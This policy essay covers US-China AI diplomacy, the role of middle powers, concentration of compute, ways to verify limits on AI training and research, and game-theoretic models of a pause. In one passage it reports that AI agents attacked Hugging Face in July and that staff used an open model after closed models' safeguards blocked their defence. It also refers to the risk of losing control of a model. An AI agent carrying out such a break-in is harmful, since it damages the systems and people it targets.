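
One argument for a coalition that keeps advanced chips from China is that it lengthens the coalition's lead, and a developer with a long lead can slow down for safety without falling behind. The coalition could also offer to loosen the chip controls, which was one of Xi's main requests in September. Some of its equipment would be useful under a joint agreement too, because officials enforcing a limit on AI training would need to know where chips go. For example, Pax Silica's planned pilot in Panama, with up to $50 million from the State Department, would check sensitive cargo using cryptographic shipment records.

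China sees the coalition as hostile, although the San Francisco Declaration does not name China. Its foreign ministry responded by repeating its objection to exclusive blocs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese newspaper also cites a June AP report that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow. If so, the longer the controls last, the less leverage negotiators will have. Other countries have also begun to distrust safety arguments. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg.

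Economic pressure has not stopped the talks so far. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the leaders met in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reported. This is weak evidence that export limits and negotiation are compatible, because the talks required almost nothing of either side. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because China would have to accept it while behind in chips, and would reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to freeze its lead.

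The answer therefore depends on whether the United States would relax some of the controls in return for a limit that it can check. If it would, the controls are a bargaining asset, but if it intends to keep them whatever China does, China gains nothing by agreeing to the limit. The administration has not publicly offered such a trade, and Trump's remarks about winners and losers suggest he doesn't have one in mind.

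### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are states with diplomatic or industrial weight that do not host the leading AI developers. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador, argued that these states could lead "from the middle" by pooling resources and using their markets and regulations. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records what she and several ministers proposed.

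They are strongest in chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of those chips, and two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

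These suppliers are more useful for enforcing a deal that the United States supports than for imposing one. They could in principle refuse to equip either superpower's developers until those developers accepted common rules. But the United States has leverage over them, because ASML's machines use light sources made in California and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe has weakened its bargaining power by failing to agree on a common chip policy. A refusal would also affect only future chips, and developers could keep using those they have.

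Less powerful countries can also help with testing. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi meeting that her country had to wait for research and trials to establish a safe distance behind the A380, a very large airliner whose wake can endanger other aircraft. She wanted practical testing tools for AI on the same principle. Malaysia set up an AI safety network for South-East Asia while it chaired the regional bloc ASEAN in 2025. Its minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants the network to outlast changes of government and help members enforce standards, which would otherwise be only "strong on paper".

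Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on AI risks and best practices for testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its own AI safety institute at the time. Arrangements like this give a smaller state a second opinion on a model, but only if the testers have access to it, which the developer or its government can withdraw.

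Middle powers can also mediate, because few of them have chosen a side. Science and Technology Daily quotes a September report by CSIS, an American think tank, as saying that many of them are "joining everything". The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the leaders' Call for Control. Such states can carry proposals between rivals and can host meetings, as Switzerland did in 2024. In September 2026, however, the United States and China negotiated their incident channel without a mediator. They disagree about what to limit, and a neutral host cannot settle that for them.

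The last source of influence is market access. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in New Delhi that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population and a little over two-fifths of its economic output. The other states could use their economic power by jointly refusing to buy models sold without terms like those Barbados wants.

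But a sales ban works on companies that need customers, and would have much less effect on a model that a company uses only internally or that a government pays for. Countries that imposed the ban would also have to give up the product, and few will want to do that alone. Collective market pressure is therefore better suited to getting companies to accept testing, disclosure and liability than to getting them to stop training.

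### How concentrated frontier AI is

The choice between two powers and every state depends largely on how many countries could build a frontier model, and how soon. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. A US–China agreement would therefore cover most of the places where frontier training could happen today.

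The gap in models is smaller than the gap in hardware. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Roytburg reports that during the July break-in at Hugging Face, the safeguards of closed American models blocked the staff's defensive work, and they used an open Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents. A two-power deal could stop future open-weight releases, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

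A rough calculation, using the tenfold fall in training costs every two years that Ho and colleagues cited, shows how long other states would need. The United States has 7.5 times as much computing power as all countries other than China combined. If those countries pooled theirs, they could match today's American models in about 21 months:

2 years × log₁₀(75 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.75 years

This is close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expected. But the same method gives China a lag of about 17 months, more than twice the average that Epoch AI measured. Followers can copy published methods, learn from the leader's models and rent chips abroad. The remaining countries, though, are unlikely to pool all their chips, and most have fewer experienced developers than China. A lag of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

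A limit on training needs both the United States and China, and for a short time those two might be enough. The chip suppliers should join at the start, because they can lengthen that time by controlling who gets new hardware. Everyone else with the money for a large data centre would have to join before that time runs out, on terms at least as attractive as staying out. The two powers will have much less time to bring the others in if Chinese factories begin to export advanced AI chips in large numbers, or if open-weight models close the remaining gap.

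## Whether compliance can be checked

Neither the United States nor China would limit its AI training on the other's word alone, so an agreement would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better verification can make new agreements possible. They cite the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which followed advances in missile verification.

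Nearly every proposal for verifying AI agreements starts from compute, because AI chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they fit on a disk and anyone who has them can copy them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers tracking electricity, but electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would be far more intrusive.

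### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer spends 90 days training a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2023 US executive order required a report. Assume each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cautious figure for an Nvidia H100, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

- Work: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
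- Time: 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- Chips: (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000
- Power: 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $1 billion, and the electricity needed could supply more than 35,000 American homes. Few suppliers could fill the order, and the site would need a large grid connection, so a foreign government has a fair chance of noticing.

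That chance falls as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The table applies both rates to the same model, chips and 90-day period.

| Years from now | Needs fall by a factor of 3 a year | Needs fall by a factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts |
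| 1 | 11,000 chips, 15 megawatts | 540 chips, 0.75 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 chips, 5 megawatts | 9 chips, 13 kilowatts |
| 3 | 1,200 chips, 1.7 megawatts | 1 chip |

Doubling a chip's speed also halves the number of chips needed. Even without faster chips, 16 H100s would be enough after about seven years at the low rate and less than two at the high rate. The halt that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would let anyone keep that many unmonitored.

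A limit that depends on counting chips becomes less effective over time, and estimates of how quickly differ twentyfold. Baker and colleagues accept that no check can prevent a given level of capability from spreading forever. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI development, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### What has to be checked

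Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove to its rivals:

- The owners of large computing clusters have described accurately what their chips did.
- Those activities comply with the agreed rules.
- The declared clusters did nothing else on a large scale.
- No large cluster is missing from the declarations.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so a system is about as good as its weakest check. This is a reason to use several methods that fail in different ways. Inspectors can test declarations and a chip register using the other methods.

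| Method | What it shows | What a rival learns | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where large clusters are and what they do | Locations; details of use could include model weights and training code | No agreement between states requires them |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip, and which chips are missing | How much computing power a country has, and who owns it | No international register |
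| Physical inspection | That declared chips are present and stay there | The hardware, the building and perhaps its neighbours | Feasible now, if the host gives access |
| Location checks in chips | Roughly where a chip is | Little beyond that | Feasible soon; no law requires them |
| Activity checks in chips | What a chip has run | Very little if the security holds, trade secrets if it fails | In part; not secure enough against states |
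| Devices attached to chips | Whether traffic or power use fits the declaration | As for activity checks in chips | Mostly proposals |
| Intelligence gathering | Suspicious sites, purchases and hiring | Whatever the spies find; an accuser may have to expose sources | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | What the person knows, unless rules narrow the questions | Yes, in other fields |

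### Declarations, registers and inspection

Governments could probably agree to declare where their data centres are. Such a list could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring what the chips are doing is much harder to accept, because a full declaration would include the model itself.

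*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Such data centres may be difficult to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, but the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor.

This works better for future chips than for those already sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these chips were as fast as those in the example above, they could carry out about 14 such training runs at once. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for one run.

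The United States restricts exports of AI chips but has only patchy means of tracking them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the responsible agency had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Investigators have secretly put trackers in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Tracking selected shipments for investigations falls far short of keeping a register of chips.

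Inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, so that they can admit foreigners later without exposing anything else. Barnett describes a last resort, in which two governments that trust no other method switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This would be convincing, but both countries would lose the use of their existing models.

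### Checks built into hardware

Trusted servers can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. The method works only if the key stays secret, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

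Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five ways of locating chips and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspection met these criteria. The team simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Feldgoise said timed signals still have serious limitations, and he would keep inspection for following up on leads.

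Congress may soon require something of this kind for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, is part of the negotiations over this year's defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would allow "periodic" audits as one way to meet it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can. This objection is sound because announced visits provide much weaker evidence of compliance.

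The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

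Under the law, American officials would learn where exported American chips are, but China would learn nothing about the much larger number inside the United States. An agreement would need the same check on both countries' chips, including those Huawei makes.

Proving what a chip has computed is the harder half of the problem, because the proof must not give away the model. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that would reveal only whether the work followed the rules:

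1. As the developer's chips work, they produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without disclosing them.
2. The developer later sends the data and program, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment, then test it against the rules.
4. The neutral centre releases the verdict and nothing else.

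Some of the technology for checking compliance already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on data that none of them can see. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. The neutral data centre is still a proposal.

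Chips also raise a trust problem that better engineering may not solve. The United States would have to trust data from Huawei chips, and China would have to trust data from Nvidia chips, but nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network, which the two countries could make together on older production lines. They think engineers might build and install such devices within months, but concede that nobody knows how much money or time it would take to do this everywhere.

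A simpler idea is to restrict what chips can do without inspecting what they compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code.

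Three reports from 2025 and 2026 agree that the technology for checking compliance is not ready. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought that the checks in and around chips could probably be evaded until much more research had been done on them. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant development. These sources are less independent than they look, because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote both of the 2025 reports, and Scher co-wrote one of them.

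### Intelligence and insiders

An agreement signed next year would therefore depend mostly on people to check compliance. Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained building work, power lines, chip purchases and recruitment without the other side's consent. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. But spies and satellites rarely show what a known data centre is computing. A government that finds evidence of a violation may be unable to convince others without revealing how it knows.

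Insiders can expose any kind of violation, including a false declaration that looks correct from outside. Scher would reward them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which matters if the violator is a government. Inspectors could also interview staff, as they may already do at facilities inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

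Nobody can say how often insiders would report a violation. It depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to those who ordered it. As AI systems take over more of the work, projects will probably have fewer researchers who could report one.

### Checking research

Scher's June 2026 paper asks how anyone could check the research ban that Scher and colleagues wanted alongside their limit on chips. He leaves open which research it would cover, and lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

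| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of technology | 3 | Protecting models, data and algorithms that could speed up research |

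Research is harder to detect than training because it can use far fewer chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The training example involves 4,000 times as many chips, and the proposed halt would leave clusters twice as large as eight H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

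The task is less hopeless for three reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a cluster that inspectors can see. If they used a secretly developed method on a monitored cluster, reviewers of the training code could recognise it as new. Finally, perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

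Scher prefers automated review for organisations that declare themselves. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which a person would then examine. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system saw everything and that nobody had fooled it. Human auditors could work alongside it, like the resident inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

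Compliance is hardest to check when a data centre is secret, especially once AI can do the research itself. Until then, a secret project needs rare experts as well as chips, and the experts may talk, but afterwards it needs only chips and a capable model. If the leading companies are as close to automating AI research as they believe, checking may soon become harder.

Governments could misuse their powers here too, since the measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have never shown to be reliable for screening. Even Scher, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the proposal for a halt, remains unsure how easily states could verify a research ban. A cap on large training runs is much more likely to be checkable.

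### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, who works at the same institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. The paper describes 15 developments, in four groups, that would make restraint harder. Governments could lose track of chips. Training limits could stop working because algorithms improve or training is spread across many small sites. Someone could create a model that is itself dangerous or could help build a dangerous one. Restraint could also become politically impossible, for example because the economy depends on ever better AI or because the United States and China are at war.

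Barnett also rates how easily governments could undo each development. Four are reversible, including a state's refusal to accept inspectors. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to many owners. The other five all concern algorithms or models, and are almost impossible to reverse because a widely known method can't be made secret again.

Creating a dangerous model is on the last list because nobody can prove that they have deleted one. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Even if a government destroyed every copy, it could not convince its rivals that it had, so they would want to monitor the use of AI too. That is a far bigger job than monitoring training, because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

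Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and fund research on monitoring. They would also keep chip production concentrated, require AI companies to report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rivals about where large data centres are.

Most of these proposals look sensible even to someone who doubts a halt will ever be necessary, because they would also help with export controls and ordinary regulation. Two have larger drawbacks. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them access through cloud companies instead, which would strengthen a few very large firms. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep the supply chain concentrated, but could make China less likely to agree.

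The argument about timing is weaker than the list of measures. Barnett concedes that nobody can tell where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. This supports precautions with few drawbacks, but the same argument could have been made in 2023 and could be made again every year, so it cannot show that a measure with serious drawbacks has become urgent. Better evidence for urgency is that chips are spreading to more countries and companies are now trying to automate research.

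### The nuclear comparison

Many of these ideas come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews each country about once a year, comparing what the state reports with what inspectors find and what the agency learns from other sources, such as trade data or news reports. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with evidence the state does not control.

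*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping records on AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies, which has partly begun, is rated moderately feasible. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to the agency's accounts of nuclear material, is rated low because no international body has the power to demand one.

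The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of plutonium, which the IAEA has long put at 8 kilograms, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Plutonium gives off radiation that instruments can measure, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as a permitted one. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so an inspector who sees them could leave with the model.

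The politics also differ, because the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to cover the two leading powers. The American and Soviet arms treaties are a closer precedent, because two rivals that deeply distrusted each other let inspectors into sensitive nuclear sites. Neither side demanded certainty. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended the 1987 missile treaty even though, he said, "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

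Some features of AI make compliance easier to check. There are far fewer factories that can make advanced chips than mines that can produce uranium, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation to see whether they get the same result.

But even good inspection rights do not help if governments do not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

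## Whether states would keep to an agreement

An AI agreement would last only if each government preferred compliance to secret cheating and was willing to act if its rival cheated.

### A game between two countries

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this choice as a game between a country that leads in AI and one that follows. Each can pause or continue developing more capable AI. The table shows the payoffs in Gan's worked example, with the leader's first.

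| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They share control equally, so each gets 2, unless one succeeds in advancing alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

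Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But each gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

Greater fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable, but racing may remain stable too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows why. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2, and a country can raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 75% by speeding up alone. Speeding up then gains it 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the expected harm from a rushed project is less than 2, both countries speed up. If the harm is greater, neither wants to speed up first. But once one country rushes, both face the danger, and in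 this model a second rushed project adds nothing to it. The other country then gains by speeding up too, because doing so restores its even chance of finishing first.

Two outcomes are therefore stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects from the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma. Governments can also drift into a race through a series of small decisions. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two safe players do better overall than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk of ruin exceeds about 13%, but the unsafe choice still has a higher payoff in every round.

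### How a pause runs out of time

Monitoring can make restraint worthwhile, but Gan finds that it has to become more intensive the longer a pause lasts. The argument starts with how a follower catches up. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

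catch-up time ÷ months behind = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice the lag. Gan's full model has a follower six months behind that needs 12 months.

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner. This shortens the response window, the time the other country has to act before the breach becomes decisive.

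The model then compares the monitoring that deters cheating with the monitoring that both countries would pay for:

1. Monitors discover a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a window of w months, the chance of a discovery is 1 − e^(−m × w).
2. After a discovery the other country resumes development, and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. Without one, it gets 3.2.
3. Cheating stops being worthwhile when m × w reaches ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383. This corresponds to a 32% chance of discovery.
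4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Cooperation gains each country 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 compared with racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.
5. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Would both cooperate? |
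|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

At month 18.9, catch-up time falls to the length of the critical window. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from it than it gained from cooperating. Even before month 18.9, the agreement is not self-enforcing, because both countries still race if each expects the other to cheat.

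A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A nervous government might insist on a 90% chance of discovery. At the start of the pause, that would take six times as much monitoring as a 32% chance and cost 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating.

The end date changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
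|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not actually break down at month 31.8, because too little of the example's 36-month pause is left by then for a secret project to catch up.

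Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so none of these dates is a forecast. The date depends most on how fast computing power grows and how much monitoring costs.

Another important assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes work at month 36 and is still first to reach the model's final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower's cheating is not decisive. Gan also assumes that a leader cheating in secret would always need 12 months for a decisive breakthrough. If that time instead shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

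In every variation Gan tested, the window shrank as computing power grew, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the date. This is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. Limiting the number of new chips as well as the training of new models would address the cause directly, though Gan takes the growth of computing power as given.

### What made states comply with other treaties

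*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make other treaties more effective.

Trade agreements have an advantage in getting states to comply. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others keeping their promises, and one member can bring a claim against another.

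The Montreal Protocol applied some of this to ozone-depleting chemicals. Its trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty were meant to stop manufacturers from moving their factories there to escape the rules, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries got extra time and money, and expert panels helped every country choose substitute chemicals. The OECD also credits the protocol with a new procedure for tightening the limits step by step. These measures made joining cheaper over time and staying out more expensive. *Lessons for COP30* reports that countries have phased out 98% of the chemicals.

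Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, notes that the episode led the treaty's members to identify weaknesses in its institutions. But the scientists found the emissions by measuring the air, which required no one's permission, and a secret supply of CFC-11 gave no country a military advantage. Breaches of an AI agreement could not be detected this way, and secret AI development could give a country a military advantage. Frontier AI also has no full substitute, although specialised systems could provide some of its benefits.

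Arms control is closer to the AI problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they help the other side win a war. Without that danger, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

States could check compliance with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s because large warships took years to build and spies could count them. The same states failed to limit aircraft because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

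In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 missile treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

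A large data centre is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are computing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspections could expose secrets about both. They would prefer that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. This could help with weapons, but it would not stop a civilian developer from losing control of a model. Gan's monitoring cost does not include the risk of exposing secrets, so the time limit would be tighter for governments that worry about that risk.

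Leaving verification out makes a treaty easier to sign. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Russia admitted this only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol, partly because it feared the protocol would expose military and commercial secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that even an agreement to interpret the convention as requiring states to screen synthetic DNA orders would be hard to reach today. This counts against signing a broad AI treaty first and adding verification later, unless the treaty at least sets a date for adding it.

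### Enforcement between great powers

Pessimists doubt that any agreement, however designed, would bind the United States and China. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. No court can compel the United States or China to comply. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers binding coordination nearly impossible at present.

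Recent history partly supports the pessimists. Besides Russia's suspension of New START, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three treaties that the parties had abandoned earlier, including the 1987 missile treaty. But that treaty lasted three decades. The Soviet Union hardly shared American aims either, yet it accepted limits that both sides could check. Opposed aims seem to narrow what rivals can agree on without making agreement impossible.

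The more ambitious reply is that fear of a shared catastrophe can make restraint serve each country's own interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then give three ranges:

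- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier, if the other side believed it. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

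Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Both governments still support rapid development, which suggests that their officials do not believe the 15% figure or are discounting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

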